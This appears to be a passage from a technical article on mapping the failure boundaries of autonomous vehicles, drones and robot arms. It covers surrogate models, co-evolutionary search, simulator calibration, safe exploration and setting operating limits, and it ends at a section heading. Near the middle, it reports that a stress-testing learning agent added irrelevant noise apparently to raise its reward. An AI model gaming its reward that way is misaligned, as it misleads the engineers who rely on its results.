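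SYSAI's surrogate model is a set of regression trees. Each tree divides the parameter space into parts and fits a simple model to each part, so the prediction can change abruptly from one part to the next. Disagreement between the trees indicates how uncertain the prediction is. SYSAI chooses new tests using a rule similar to contour improvement, which favours conditions near the predicted boundary.

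It then describes the safe region with geometric shapes suited to the application, which designers can read more easily than thousands of labelled points. He and colleagues note that many other methods use boxes with sides parallel to the axes. Boxes are simple but can leave out much of the safe region. The largest square inside a circular safe region covers 64 per cent of it, and the equivalent box in ten dimensions covers only 0.4 per cent.

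He and colleagues do not compare the number of runs used to make their maps with the number another method would need. Each run down the runway takes about three minutes in real time, according to He and Schumann in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, so a thousand runs would take 50 hours.

In this 2024 follow-up, He and Schumann compared two networks for the same aircraft. One had a small bias when the aircraft was on one side of the centre line. The other did better there but made substantial errors when the aircraft was far out on the opposite side. Both steered the aircraft satisfactorily because the controller tolerated their errors, so a map of the networks' errors alone would have exaggerated the danger. He and Schumann also used SYSAI's results in a runtime monitor that switches between the networks.

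### When the same condition can pass or fail

If repeated tests of a condition x give different results, x has its own chance of failure, r(x), between 0 and 1. The failure probability then becomes

P = ∫ r(x) f(x) dx,

where f is the density of the operating distribution and the integral runs over the whole operational space, because even a mostly safe condition contributes a little. The boundary widens into a band, and engineers have to choose which chance of failure to draw as the line.

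Suppose a car with a camera-based emergency brake fails to stop for a pedestrian with probability

r(v) = 1/(1 + exp(−(v − 50)/2)),

where v is its speed in km/h.

| Speed | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| 40.8 km/h | 1% |
| 45.6 km/h | 10% |
| 50.0 km/h | 50% |
| 54.4 km/h | 90% |

Suppose speeds follow a normal distribution with a mean of 40 km/h and a standard deviation of 5 km/h. If engineers treated 50 km/h as a hard boundary, they would calculate a failure probability of 2.3 per cent. The true value is 5.2 per cent, because some failures occur below 50 km/h and cars travel much more often at speeds just below 50 km/h than just above it.

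Finding the 1 per cent line by testing each speed separately would take too many runs, because by the rule of three, engineers need about 300 runs without a failure to show that the chance of failure at one speed is at most 1 per cent. They therefore have to combine results from neighbouring conditions, either with a surrogate model or by counting failures in a small region.

A Gaussian process classifier automatically combines pass/fail results to predict the chance of failure. A prediction of 50 per cent may only reflect a lack of nearby tests, but when outcomes are random it can also mean that the system fails half the time under that condition. Engineers can tell the two apart by counting the nearby tests and repeating some of them.

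The traffic-jam study by Batsch and colleagues was an early application of such a classifier to automated vehicles. They took the idea of a performance boundary from work on an unmanned underwater vehicle. Their simulated car used a preset radar model with no sensor uncertainty, so the study does not test the harder case of a neural network with random outcomes. They also chose all their simulations in advance, whereas later methods place simulations near the predicted boundary.

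### Searching for scenarios and detection errors together

Engineers can also vary the network's output instead of searching raw images. In *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search*, Sharifi, Shin and colleagues (2023) used a method called MLCSHE to replace the output of a car's obstacle detector with invented detections and simulate how the rest of the car responded. The car, controlled by the open-source driving system Pylot, had to stay at least 1.5 m from the vehicle in front.

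Seven parameters described the scenario, including the road, the weather and the number of pedestrians. Each invented obstacle needed another 11: its type, when it appeared and disappeared, and the four edges of its box in the image at the start and at the end. With up to two obstacles, the search had 29 variables.

MLCSHE divides these variables between two groups of candidates, one of scenarios and one of detector outputs:

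1. Start with ten random scenarios and ten random detector outputs.
2. Combine scenarios with outputs and simulate each pair.
3. Score every pair by how close it seems to be to the failure boundary. Give each scenario and each output the score of its best pair.
4. Keep up to three members of each group as partners for the next round: the best one and some random ones that differ from it.
5. Create new scenarios and outputs by mixing and randomly changing good ones, and return to step 2.

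The score allows for random outcomes, which occur because the simulator moves pedestrians at random. For each pair, MLCSHE takes all simulated pairs within a certain distance and calculates the share that failed, with a confidence interval. Sharifi and colleagues drew the boundary where 10 per cent fail. The score is the distance from 10 per cent to the farther end of the interval, divided by 0.9 so that it lies between 0 and 1. A lower score is better. If one of ten nearby pairs failed, the 95 per cent interval runs from 2 to 40 per cent and the score is 0.34.

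Each simulation took about five minutes, so they limited each search to 1,300 simulations. They repeated each search ten times. They compared MLCSHE with random search and with an ordinary genetic algorithm, which evolves all 29 variables together. The table shows the average number of boundary points found, counting only points that differ from each other by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The second column is calculated from the scoring formula for 95 per cent intervals.

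| Score must be below | Neighbouring simulations needed | Random search | Genetic algorithm | MLCSHE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 4,300 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.03 | about 470 | 0 | 3.8 | 0 |
| 0.05 | about 160 | 0 | 9.2 | 19.4 |
| 0.10 | 35 | 0.5 | 18.8 | 57.5 |
| 0.15 | 13 | 4.6 | 26.0 | 82.0 |
| 0.20 | 10 | 17.0 | 29.8 | 101.6 |

No method could reach a score of 0.01 with 1,300 simulations. Reaching 0.03 requires running more than a third of those simulations in one neighbourhood, which suits the genetic algorithm because it concentrates on a few regions. MLCSHE spreads its simulations more widely and found more distinct points at the looser limits.

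The two loosest limits, 0.15 and 0.20, are too loose to define a boundary. If ten neighbouring simulations all pass, the score is 0.197, so a point can count as a boundary point at the 0.20 limit even though nothing near it has failed. The same happens at the 0.15 limit with 13 passes. It cannot happen at 0.10 or below, so the threefold advantage at 0.10 is the best evidence for MLCSHE. Its lead at 0.05 is less certain, because Sharifi and colleagues call the difference significant but the p-value of 0.049 is above their own significance threshold of 0.01.

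A failure share of 10 per cent in a neighbourhood could also mean either that every condition there fails one time in ten, or that a tenth of the neighbourhood lies beyond a hard boundary and always fails. The confidence interval assumes independent samples, but the search is designed to favour certain conditions.

Because the search does not use a particular detector, its results remain useful after engineers retrain or replace theirs, but they do not show how likely each detection error is. Some may be errors no real detector would make. To calculate a failure probability, engineers would need to measure how often their own detector makes each kind of error in each scenario. *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Sharifi, 2024) followed this work with networks that forecast safety violations during operation.

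### Reducing the number of variables

Even scenario parameters can be too numerous for a surrogate model. Engineers can reduce the number by leaving out variables that hardly matter, combining several variables into one, or splitting the problem into parts.

To find out which variables matter, engineers can start from a random condition and change one variable at a time, then repeat this from other starting points. With 30 variables and ten starting points, this takes 310 runs. If only four variables matter, a grid with ten settings per variable shrinks from 10³⁰ conditions to 10,000.

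This screening can discard a variable that matters only in a small region. In the moose test, grip has no effect on the tipping margin at low speed, but at high speed it determines whether the car tips. Dirt on the aircraft's camera lens also had little effect in most positions. Engineers should look at each variable's largest effect as well as its average effect, and vary the discarded variables at random in some later tests.

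Several variables may also act through one combination. Suppose fog, dusk and dirt all reduce contrast, and the margin is

g = 1 − (0.5 × fog + 0.3 × dusk + 0.2 × dirt).

Every variable matters, so screening would keep all three, but the map needs only one axis: the sum in brackets. The active subspace method looks for such combinations from the slopes of the margin. It calculates the matrix

C = E[∇g ∇gᵀ],

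where ∇g is the vector of slopes and the average runs over the operating distribution. The eigenvectors of C with large eigenvalues are the directions in which the margin changes. In this example there is only one, proportional to (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

Betti and colleagues point out that nobody knows in advance how many tests it takes to reveal such a structure. The slopes can also be misleading for a learned component. If the margin is a constant 5 m on one side of a jump and a constant −1 m on the other, every measured slope is zero and C contains no information about the jump.

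Splitting the problem avoids this difficulty when engineers know how its parts fit together. Agrell and Dahl fitted separate surrogates to different parts of a calculation. MLCSHE splits the search instead, but it still has to simulate scenarios and detector outputs together, because a missed vehicle may be harmless on an empty road but dangerous at a junction. This dependence limits how much splitting helps. If a scenario is dangerous only with one rare detection error, MLCSHE may discard it before trying that error.

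### Boundaries with a jump

A car's detector may miss a stopped truck in slightly thicker fog, making the margin jump from 5 m to −1 m without passing through zero.

Using a surrogate that predicts the margin can then lead to poor choices of test. Suppose the car passes at a fog density of 0.5 and fails at 0.7, and the margin jumps below zero at 0.52. A straight line between the two margins crosses zero at 0.667, close to the failing test. The car also fails when tested there, and the new line crosses zero at 0.639. This method takes eight tests to narrow the uncertain range to 0.05. Testing halfway between the last pass and the last failure, which ignores the size of the margin, takes two.

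Betti and colleagues (2026) therefore use only the pass/fail results, with a support vector machine as the surrogate. It gives a function f(x) that is positive on one side of the predicted boundary, negative on the other and zero on it. Choosing the conditions where f is closest to zero has a drawback, because the tests tend to cluster on one stretch of the boundary. Betti and colleagues spread them out as follows:

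1. Fit the support vector machine to the results so far.
2. Generate 2,000 candidates with a probability density proportional to exp(−25 f(x)²). A candidate with f = 0.5 is then about 500 times less likely than one on the predicted boundary.
3. Choose a batch of candidates that are far from each other and from earlier tests.
4. Run the tests and return to step 1.

In step 2, each candidate can move a long way along the predicted boundary but not far from it. Generating candidates for a campaign of 200 tests takes about a minute of computing.

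They compared this method with a Gaussian process that predicts the size of the response and chooses tests with the straddle rule. They measured accuracy with the F₁ score, which is 1 for a perfect map. When the two regions are equally large, a score of 0.97 means about 3 per cent of conditions are mislabelled.

- **A ball rolling between two hollows**, with three variables and 250 tests. The Gaussian process did well with few tests but never reached 0.97, unlike the support vector machine.
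- **A genetic switch with two stable states**, with four variables and 250 tests. The Gaussian process did not reach 0.95 in any repetition. The new method reached 0.99 in some.
- **Water flowing over a hill after a dam break**, with four variables and 200 tests. The Gaussian process again struggled, because the response changes steeply at the boundary.

The Gaussian process used a kernel suited to rough functions, and Betti and colleagues retuned it after every round, so an unsuitable smooth kernel does not explain these results. But none of the systems contained a learned component, and each always gave the same result for the same input. If outcomes were random, a support vector machine could bend its boundary to fit chance failures.

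The method also has trouble with complicated boundaries. On a strongly curved boundary in two dimensions, random sampling gave the best map in the early rounds, because the first estimate was too poor to guide the tests. A larger first batch would help. Betti and colleagues also acknowledge that their method refines a boundary the first batch already found, and they see no clear reason why it would discover a separate failure region.

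### Failure maps of learned policies

A learned policy chooses a system's actions directly, for example by steering a car or moving a robot arm. Several studies from 2026 test such policies over a range of conditions, but they do not yet provide a detailed, independently checked map of the failure boundary.

*Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) tests a learned policy for stunt driving. Training typically fixes the road surface and the vehicle's initial state, and a policy usually appears reliable under those conditions. The study instead derives its test parameters from the physical ways in which the manoeuvre can fail. A trial counts as acceptable only if the car completes the manoeuvre while the policy is in control and is still recoverable when the policy hands back control. Of 1,152 simulated trials, 16.9 per cent met this standard.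 This share of the tested conditions does not measure the success rate in use. The results are to be used to select safe zones for tests with a real vehicle.

In *ROBOGATE*, Kim (2026) mapped a much larger set of conditions for robot arms that pick up and place objects. First, two arms made 10,000 simulated attempts each, spread evenly over the parameter ranges. One arm had eight parameters, including friction, mass and object size. For this arm, Kim then divided the range of each continuous parameter into ten bins and kept those with a success rate between 30 and 70 per cent. Another 10,000 attempts went into the region where these bins overlap. All 30,000 attempts took less than 14 hours on one workstation.

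The result includes a formula for the friction at which this arm succeeds half the time:

μ* = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m),

where m is the object's mass in kilograms. An object of 0.5 kg needs a friction coefficient of 0.56, and one of 1 kg needs 0.82. Above about 1.4 kg, the formula requires more friction than the highest value tested, 1.2. An operator could easily turn this into a weight limit, although the formula leaves out the other six parameters.

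Choosing bins one parameter at a time can miss parts of the boundary. A bin with an 80 per cent success rate is excluded from the second stage, but a fifth of its attempts fail, so it must contain a boundary or a band of random outcomes. The evidence for the second stage is also weak. Adding its data raised the accuracy measure of Kim's risk model from 0.754 to 0.780, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Kim did not compare this with adding 10,000 evenly spread attempts instead, which might have helped as much.

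More importantly, the mapped arms followed a scripted program, not a learned policy. Kim, who works for the company behind the tool, tested seven vision-language-action models separately on 68 fixed scenarios. All seven failed every time, so there was no boundary to map, although one of them had succeeded in 97.65 per cent of attempts on a standard benchmark in another simulator. The scripted program passed all 68 scenarios but succeeded in only a third of the evenly spread attempts on the arm with eight parameters. A fixed list of scenarios can therefore make a system look perfect or useless without showing where it starts to fail.

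*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) looks for failures without mapping the boundary. In one of its methods, adaptive stress testing, a learning agent adds noise to a simulation of a truck cutting in front of the vehicle and receives a reward for causing likely failures. The trained agent also caused a collision in all 100 runs in which the truck cut in 5 m closer or farther away than in training.

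The study then grouped 300 failures into three kinds using principal component analysis, which finds the few directions in which data vary most. This reduces the number of variables after the search instead of before it, so engineers do not have to guess in advance which ones matter. But the agent added some noise unrelated to the collisions, apparently because this increased its reward, so engineers would be wrong to treat all the recorded noise as causes.

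### Choosing between surrogates and direct search

A surrogate that predicts the margin is usually the best choice when physics determines the outcome. A classifier is safer when the margin changes abruptly. Genetic algorithms and learning agents can handle more variables and do not need a smooth margin, but they usually need more tests.

These searches still assume some regularity. A genetic algorithm makes progress only if small changes to a good candidate often produce another good one, and MLCSHE's score assumes that neighbouring simulations have similar chances of failure. If neighbouring conditions had unrelated outcomes, no search could do better than random testing. Like surrogates, searches can also miss isolated failure regions.

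Before choosing between a smooth surrogate and a classifier, engineers can check whether the margin jumps at the boundary by repeatedly halving the gap between a passing condition and a failing one. If the margins on both sides shrink towards zero, a smooth surrogate is suitable. If they stay apart however close the two conditions get, for example at 5 m and −1 m, engineers should use a classifier. Repeating the last few tests shows whether the outcomes are random. If they are, engineers need to estimate the chance of failure at each condition. The boundary can also differ from place to place, so they should check for a jump at several points along it. The car in the fog example may fail gradually where its brakes are the limit and suddenly where its detector is.

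## Checking the map against the real system

Engineers make most failure maps in simulation, where a failure costs little and harms nobody. Such a map shows where the simulated system fails, but the real one may fail elsewhere. Agrell and colleagues give the example of the Falcon Heavy rocket. SpaceX could not test it as a whole before its first launch in February 2018, so engineers relied on computer models and on experience with similar rockets. Both side boosters landed upright, but the core booster missed its landing ship by 90 m and crashed into the sea because it had too little ignition fluid to relight two engines. If a simulator always gave the booster enough fluid, it would never show this failure, however many landings engineers simulated.

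### How simulator error moves the boundary

If a simulator of the taller car from the moose test puts the centre of mass at 0.85 m instead of 0.90 m, it overstates the tipping margin by 0.049. Near the boundary the margin falls by about 0.033 per km/h, so the simulated boundary is 0.049/0.033, or about 1.5 km/h, too high. At drivers' usual speeds on this bend, this error lowers the estimated failure probability from 1.1 to 0.5 per cent.

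In general, the boundary moves by roughly the error in the margin divided by the margin's slope. If the margin fell only a tenth as fast, the same error would move the boundary by about 15 km/h. Surrogate error has a similar effect, but engineers can find it by running the full simulator, whereas they can find simulator error only by testing the real system.

With a learned component, the error may not be gradual. A detector that recognises every computer-generated truck may miss some real ones, and the map is then missing a whole failure region.

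### Modelling the difference

The standard way to correct a simulator comes from a 2001 paper by Kennedy and O'Hagan. In its simplest form, their model is

y(x) = f(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε,

where y is the real measurement, f is the simulator's result, θ stands for physical constants that the engineers do not know exactly, and ε is measurement noise. The discrepancy δ(x) is the error that remains even with the right constants. As *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) explains, Kennedy and O'Hagan's main idea was to treat this discrepancy as a Gaussian process.

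Engineers run a few conditions both in the simulator and in reality, fit the Gaussian process to the differences, and use it to correct the simulator's predictions for all other conditions. For example, if the simulator gives a margin of 1.5 m and the fitted discrepancy is −0.6 m with a standard deviation of 0.4 m, the corrected margin is 0.9 m, with a 1.2 per cent chance of failure.

δ and θ are hard to tell apart because different combinations of them can fit the same data. Suppose a real car brakes at 8 m/s² after a delay of 0.3 seconds, and the simulator leaves out the delay. At 20 m/s, the real car stops in 31 m. The engineers can explain this with the right deceleration (θ) and a discrepancy (δ) of 6 m, or with a deceleration of 6.45 m/s² and no discrepancy. At speeds far from the one tested, the predicted discrepancy returns to zero, so the two explanations predict different stopping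 distances.

| | Stopping distance at 20 m/s | Stopping distance at 35 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s², discrepancy of 6 m near the test | 31 m | 77 m |
| 6.45 m/s², no discrepancy | 31 m | 95 m |
| Real car | 31 m | 87 m |

With the first explanation, the map would show an obstacle 80 m ahead as safe at 35 m/s, and the car would hit it.

*Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (Tuo and Wu, 2017) concludes that the approach predicts the real response more reliably than it recovers the constants. According to *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026), many researchers still consider it the gold standard for predictions between tested conditions. The review also warns that the engineers' initial assumptions about δ can keep influencing the estimated constants however much data they collect. More tests of the same kind may therefore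 not determine the constants. Measuring a second quantity helps. In this example, measuring the deceleration directly would rule out 6.45 m/s².

If the real system behaves randomly, the discrepancy varies from run to run. *Analyzing Stochastic Computer Models* (2020) describes comparing quantiles instead of single results. For the car, engineers could compare the stopping distance that 5 per cent of simulated runs exceed with the distance that 5 per cent of real runs exceed.

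### Combining many cheap runs with a few costly ones

Engineers often have several models of the same system, from a rough calculation to a detailed simulation. Chaudhuri, Marques and Willcox (2019), in *mfEGRA*, extend the EGRA method to such cases. They fit one Gaussian process to the most detailed model and another to the difference between it and each cheaper model. Each round then has two steps:

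1. Choose the condition with the highest expected feasibility (EFF), as in EGRA.
2. For each model, calculate how much a run there should change the predictions, counting changes near the failure boundary most. Divide by the cost of the run, and use the model with the highest result.

Dividing by the cost avoids the weakness of Agrell and Dahl's rule, which could favour a cheap but useless run.

The table shows how many runs of the detailed model it takes to estimate the failure probability with a median error below 0.1 per cent.

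| Problem | Price of a cheap run | EGRA | mfEGRA | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical function, two variables | 1/100 or 1/1,000 | 48 | 26 | 46% |
| Acoustic horn, three variables | 1/40 | 25 | 19 | 24% |

Chaudhuri and colleagues attribute the smaller saving for the horn to the greater computation its less detailed model requires. That is probably not the whole reason, because in one horn analysis the 76 runs of that model together took about as much computation as two detailed runs, while the method still needed 31 detailed runs. When they took the candidates from the operating distribution, the saving on the horn rose to 45 per cent.

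These problems had failure probabilities of 30 and 38 per cent, far higher than in most safety work. The saving was still 48 per cent in a version of the horn with rarer failures. The detailed models were themselves simulations. Engineers could treat a physical test as the most expensive model, but the method would then have them test real equipment near the failure boundary, and its score doesn't account for the damage a test might do.

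### Paired systems

In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) run the same scenarios on the system of interest, the target, and a cheaper proxy. They aim to find many different failures of the target with few target tests, not to trace its failure boundary.

| Task | Proxy | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a car's path | Playback of recorded traffic | Simulation that responds to the planner's decisions |
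| Picking up a can with a robot arm | Simulator | Second simulator with added visual noise |
| Walking at a commanded velocity | Simulated four-legged robot | Real four-legged robot |
| Detecting vehicles in images | Synthetic copies of road scenes | Real images of the same scenes |

To predict how severely the target will fail in an untested scenario, the method takes n similar scenarios and k further proxy runs from the same neighbourhood. It then calculates

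(average of ŷ − βs over the n scenarios) + β × (average of s over the k proxy runs),

where ŷ is the severity that a surrogate predicts for the target and s is the severity measured on the proxy. The extra proxy runs show whether the n scenarios happen to be harsher or milder than their neighbourhood as a whole. The factor β, which depends on how closely the two systems agree, sets how much of this to correct.

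If ρ is the correlation between proxy and target, the best choice of β multiplies the variance of the prediction by

1 − ρ²k/(n + k).

Even with unlimited proxy runs, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance by only 25 per cent, and a correlation of 0.15 reduces it by about 2 per cent. The correction does not remove systematic error in the surrogate.

The method looks for scenarios unlike those already tested, keeps the ones with high predicted severity, and clusters them. It then tests one scenario from each cluster.

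Parashar and colleagues report finding up to twice as many failures as other methods. On the planning task, about 32 per cent of the 170 target tests failed, compared with 21 to 23 per cent with random selection. The proxy's contribution depended on the correlation, as the formula predicts. On the road images, where the correlation was about 0.5, 24 per cent of the chosen images were failures, compared with 14 to 17 per cent without the proxy. On the planning task, the correlation was only about 0.15, and the version without the proxy found slightly more failures (35 per cent), although they were a little less varied. The gain over random selection on this task came from the choice of scenarios.

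The walking robot was the only physical machine in the study. The new method used 30 runs, 10 of them random, and about 60 per cent failed, compared with 50 per cent for an existing method that also uses a proxy. With two repetitions, this difference could be due to chance. The new method did find severe failures that the other missed. However, some failures occurred because the robot's obstacle avoidance stopped it near the cardboard boxes around the test area, so they partly reflect the size of the area. The real robot also used a different controller from the simulated one.

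Before relying on a simulator, engineers can measure its correlation with the real system on an initial set of paired simulated and real results. Thirty pairs give only a rough estimate. If the measured correlation is 0.5, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.17 to 0.73.

### Testing real equipment close to failure

Testing on the predicted boundary is unacceptable if each failure destroys a prototype. Engineers can sometimes make failure harmless, for example by using a foam dummy as the obstacle. SpaceX launched Falcon Heavy from Florida's east coast so that a failed rocket would fall into the ocean. If failure can't be made harmless, engineers can use safe exploration, which restricts testing to conditions that earlier results have shown to be safe.

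The best-known method is SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues published in 2015 for finding the best settings of a system without trying an unsafe one. For mapping, its steps are:

1. Start from a few conditions known to be safe.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the results and calculate the lower confidence bound l(x) = μ(x) − κσ(x).
3. Add a condition y to the safe set if some safe condition x satisfies l(x) − L‖x − y‖ ≥ 0, where L is the slope bound.
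4. Find the expanders, which are safe conditions where a good result would enlarge the safe set.
5. Test the most uncertain expander and return to step 2.

This is like the stepwise search with the tipping car, but it allows for uncertainty. At 38.6 km/h, the measured margin was 0.36, which allowed a next test at up to 48.2 km/h. If the true margin could be 0.05 lower, the lower bound is 0.31 and the next test can be at most 46.8 km/h.

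*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends SafeOpt to several safety requirements and proves that the safe set grows after a limited number of tests if it can still grow. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) drops the slope bound and relies on the Gaussian process alone. The most uncertain safe conditions usually lie at the edge of the safe set, so the tests move outwards.

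The chance of a failure during testing depends heavily on κ. If engineers run 50 independent tests at the edge of the safe set with κ = 1.96, each test has a 2.5 per cent chance of failing, and the chance of at least one failure is 72 per cent. To keep that chance to 1 per cent, they would need a κ of about 3.5, and even that assumes the kernel is right.

A guarantee requires bounds that hold for all conditions and all rounds at once. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) explain in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that the theoretical value of κ depends on a measure of the unknown function's complexity, which engineers can hardly derive from what they know. The traditional formulas can also give bounds so wide that exploration never starts. As far as Fiedler and colleagues know, every implementation has therefore used a rule of thumb, which voids the guarantee. Their alternative,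 LoSBO, bases safety on the slope bound and does not need the complexity measure.

Engineers must still know the slope bound, which may not exist for a learned component. Safe exploration therefore suits the physical side of a system, such as its brakes or stability, better than its perception.

### Expanding an aircraft's limits

Flight-test crews have long worked in a similar way when they test for flutter, a vibration that draws energy from the airflow and can tear off a wing or tail within seconds. Engineers calculate the speed at which flutter should begin. The crew then flies well below that speed, shakes the structure and measures the damping, which is how quickly the vibration dies away. The engineers compare the result with their prediction and clear the next speed only if they expect enough damping there.

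Suppose the damping is 5 per cent at 330 knots and 3.5 per cent at 360 knots, and the crew must keep at least 3 per cent. A straight line through the two results reaches 3 per cent at 370 knots, so the next step can be at most 10 knots. As in SafeOpt, the steps shrink near the boundary. If the damping falls more steeply as speed rises, even a 10-knot step is too long, which is one reason engineers also need a physical model.

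A flight-test team will usually stop if a result disagrees with the prediction, even when the aircraft still has plenty of damping, because the model may also be wrong at the next speed. SafeOpt, by contrast, adds such a result to its data and continues. Engineers who use it can add a similar rule, such as stopping when a result is more than three standard deviations from the prediction.

### What safe exploration cannot find

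Safe exploration approaches the boundary from the safe side and stops before reaching it, so it does not show what happens beyond the boundary, how severe the failures are or where the failure region ends.

A safe search also cannot cross a failure region. A ship, for example, may be stable at low and high speeds but vibrate dangerously in between. *BOATS* (2024) demonstrates the problem with a single parameter that is safe from 0.5 to 9 and from 12.5 to 15. The search starts in the first range and explores it safely, but never reaches the best value, 14, because it would have to pass through unsafe values. Adding a known safe value near 14 to the starting set would have let the search reach it.

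*GoSafe* (2021) looks for such separate regions. It first explores the region around the starting point. It then tries settings elsewhere, starting each experiment from a state known to be safe and interrupting it if the system gets into danger. This works only if the engineers can notice the danger and recover in time, which is often possible with a robot arm that can be stopped but not with a car that has begun to roll over.

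A system that moves must also be able to return safely from each test. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) limits exploration to states that the system can safely reach and return from. A ship exploring a narrow channel, for example, would have to stay where it has room to turn round.

SafeOpt expands the safe set in all directions. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) treats this as a weakness because many directions cannot lead to the best setting. It proposes a method that expands only towards promising directions. Engineers who want a map also need the other directions, except those the system will never encounter.

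### When the operating distribution is wrong

Even a perfect boundary gives the wrong failure probability if engineers misjudge how often each condition occurs. Suppose a drone fails when the wind speed exceeds 20 m/s, and the mean wind speed is 10 m/s.

| Distribution of wind speed | Standard deviation | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.5 m/s | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Normal | 3 m/s | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
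| Lognormal | 2.5 m/s | 1.7 × 10⁻³ |
| Weibull | 2.5 m/s | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |

Raising the standard deviation by a fifth makes failure about 14 times as likely. With 50 independent wind readings, the estimated standard deviation has an error of about 10 per cent, so an estimate of 2.5 m/s is compatible with a true value of 3 m/s. The shape of the distribution matters even more. The three distributions with a standard deviation of 2.5 m/s look similar around 10 m/s, but their failure probabilities differ by a factor of several thousand. The engineers need long wind records, especially of storms, to find out which distribution is right.

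Dependence between variables causes a similar problem. If strong wind and a strong opposing current each occur 10 per cent of the time, they coincide 1 per cent of the time if they are independent, but anywhere from 0 to 10 per cent of the time if they are not. A ship that fails only when both occur could therefore fail ten times as often as its engineers calculate by multiplying the separate frequencies.

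Wiesbrock proposes a way to write down such assumptions so that customers, developers and testers can check them. He starts with an ontology, a structured list of the objects and conditions that the system may meet and their possible attributes. The ontology divides the operational space into classes, and adding a probability to each class produces what he calls a probabilistically extended ontology. There are too many combinations to assign probabilities by hand, so engineers specify how often each value occurs and describe the dependencies with a few parameters, and an algorithm calculates the probability of each combination. He applies the method to automatic trains, with models of track curves, signals, crossings and weather.

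The classes also show where an average hides a problem. In one of Wiesbrock's examples, a system is allowed to miss at most one person in 100 million. It misses one in 10 billion light-skinned people and two in 100 million dark-skinned people. If the two groups are equally common, the average is about at the limit, even though the system misses dark-skinned people at twice the allowed rate. Engineers can avoid this by setting the limit for each group and testing each separately.

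Engineers can also re-weight old results for a new operating distribution. Suppose they ran 900 tests in calm weather and 100 in storms, and the system moves to a site where storms occur half the time. Each calm test gets a weight of 0.56 and each storm test a weight of 5. The weighted result is roughly as precise as 360 tests drawn from the new conditions. If none of the old tests took place in a storm, re-weighting can't make up for the missing storm data.

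### After retraining or a change of surroundings

Re-weighting works when the only change is how often each condition occurs. Retraining a component can move the boundary itself. A neural network uses the same parameters for every image, so training it on more images of fog can also change how well it detects trucks in sunshine. Developers so cannot assume that the map has changed only where they added data. Changes outside the network can move the boundary too. Worn tyres lengthen the stopping distance, and a new camera position changes every image.

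Engineers can keep more of the old results if they tested the parts separately.

| Change | Old results they can reuse | What they need to test |
|---|---|---|
| Different weather or traffic | All, with new weights | Conditions missing from the old tests |
| New brakes or tyres | Detector tests | Stopping distances, and the whole system near the boundary |
| Retrained detector | Stopping distances, and maps of which detection errors are dangerous | The detector, and the whole system near the boundary |
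| New camera | The same as for a retrained detector | The detector on new images, and the whole system near the boundary |

Running a retrained detector on the old camera recordings takes little effort. Recordings are less useful for testing a planner, because the recorded traffic does not react to its decisions. The correlation of 0.15 in the study by Parashar and colleagues suggests that playback may reveal little about failures once the planner's decisions affect what happens next.

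Old tests of the whole system can still guide new ones. Engineers can treat the old version as a proxy for the new one, repeat some of the tests and model the differences, as they would with a simulator. If they repeat 200 tests drawn at random from the operating distribution and every outcome stays the same, they can be 95 per cent confident, by the rule of three, that at most 1.5 per cent of outcomes have changed. This can reveal large changes, but it is far too weak to support a failure limit of one in 10,000. The 30,000 failure-free tests needed for that limit must all come from the new version, unless the engineers can show that the change does not affect the outcomes.

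Rerunning the tests that failed before is worthwhile too, but developers often add those cases to the training data, so the network may pass them because it has learned those particular examples. Testing similar conditions that were not in the training data gives better evidence that the failure region has shrunk.

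## Turning the map into operating limits, monitors and safety evidence

Once engineers have checked a failure map against the real system, they can use it to set operating limits, monitor the system in service and support an application for approval. They set the limits first because the monitor enforces them and the approval depends on them.

### Choosing a buffer

The estimated boundary makes a poor operating limit, because the true boundary is as likely to lie on the near side of it as on the far side. Operators therefore set the limit some distance inside. If the predicted margin has a standard deviation of σ near the boundary and falls by s per unit of the variable, the position of the boundary has a standard deviation of about σ/s. A buffer of z standard deviations is then

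buffer = zσ/s.

Suppose a drone fails in strong wind, and the map puts the boundary at 15 m/s. Near the boundary, the margin has a standard deviation of 0.1 and falls by 0.1 per m/s, so the boundary's position has a standard deviation of 1 m/s. Wind speeds at the site average 7 m/s and follow a Rayleigh distribution, a common model for wind.

| z | Wind limit | Chance that the limit is too high | Hours grounded per year | Permitted flights that fail |
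|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 m/s | 50% | 238 | 0.7% |
| 1 | 14 m/s | 16% | 379 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 13 m/s | 2.3% | 584 | 0.03% |
| 3 | 12 m/s | 0.13% | 871 | 0.002% |

The last column averages over the boundary's possible positions, with the wind held constant during each flight. Lowering the limit from 13 to 12 m/s prevents about 15 of every 16 remaining failures but grounds the drone for another 287 hours a year.

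Further tests near the boundary can recover some of those hours. If they halve the standard deviation to 0.5 m/s and the estimate stays at 15 m/s, a buffer of three standard deviations gives a limit of 13.5 m/s. The drone then stays grounded for 472 hours instead of 871. The operator can compare the value of about 400 extra flying hours with the cost of the tests.

The standard deviation should include simulator error as well as surrogate error. If the two errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1 m/s, the combined standard deviation is about 1.4 m/s. A margin of three standard deviations then lowers the limit to 10.8 m/s and raises the grounded time to about 1,370 hours.

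Statistics cannot determine z. The Alan Turing Institute's *Safety Envelope Testing*, a short guide to testing at the edge of a system's intended conditions, notes that safety thresholds depend on how much risk a field tolerates. A film crew can ground its drone until the weather calms, but grounding a drone that delivers blood to a hospital may also put patients at risk.

### The operational design domain

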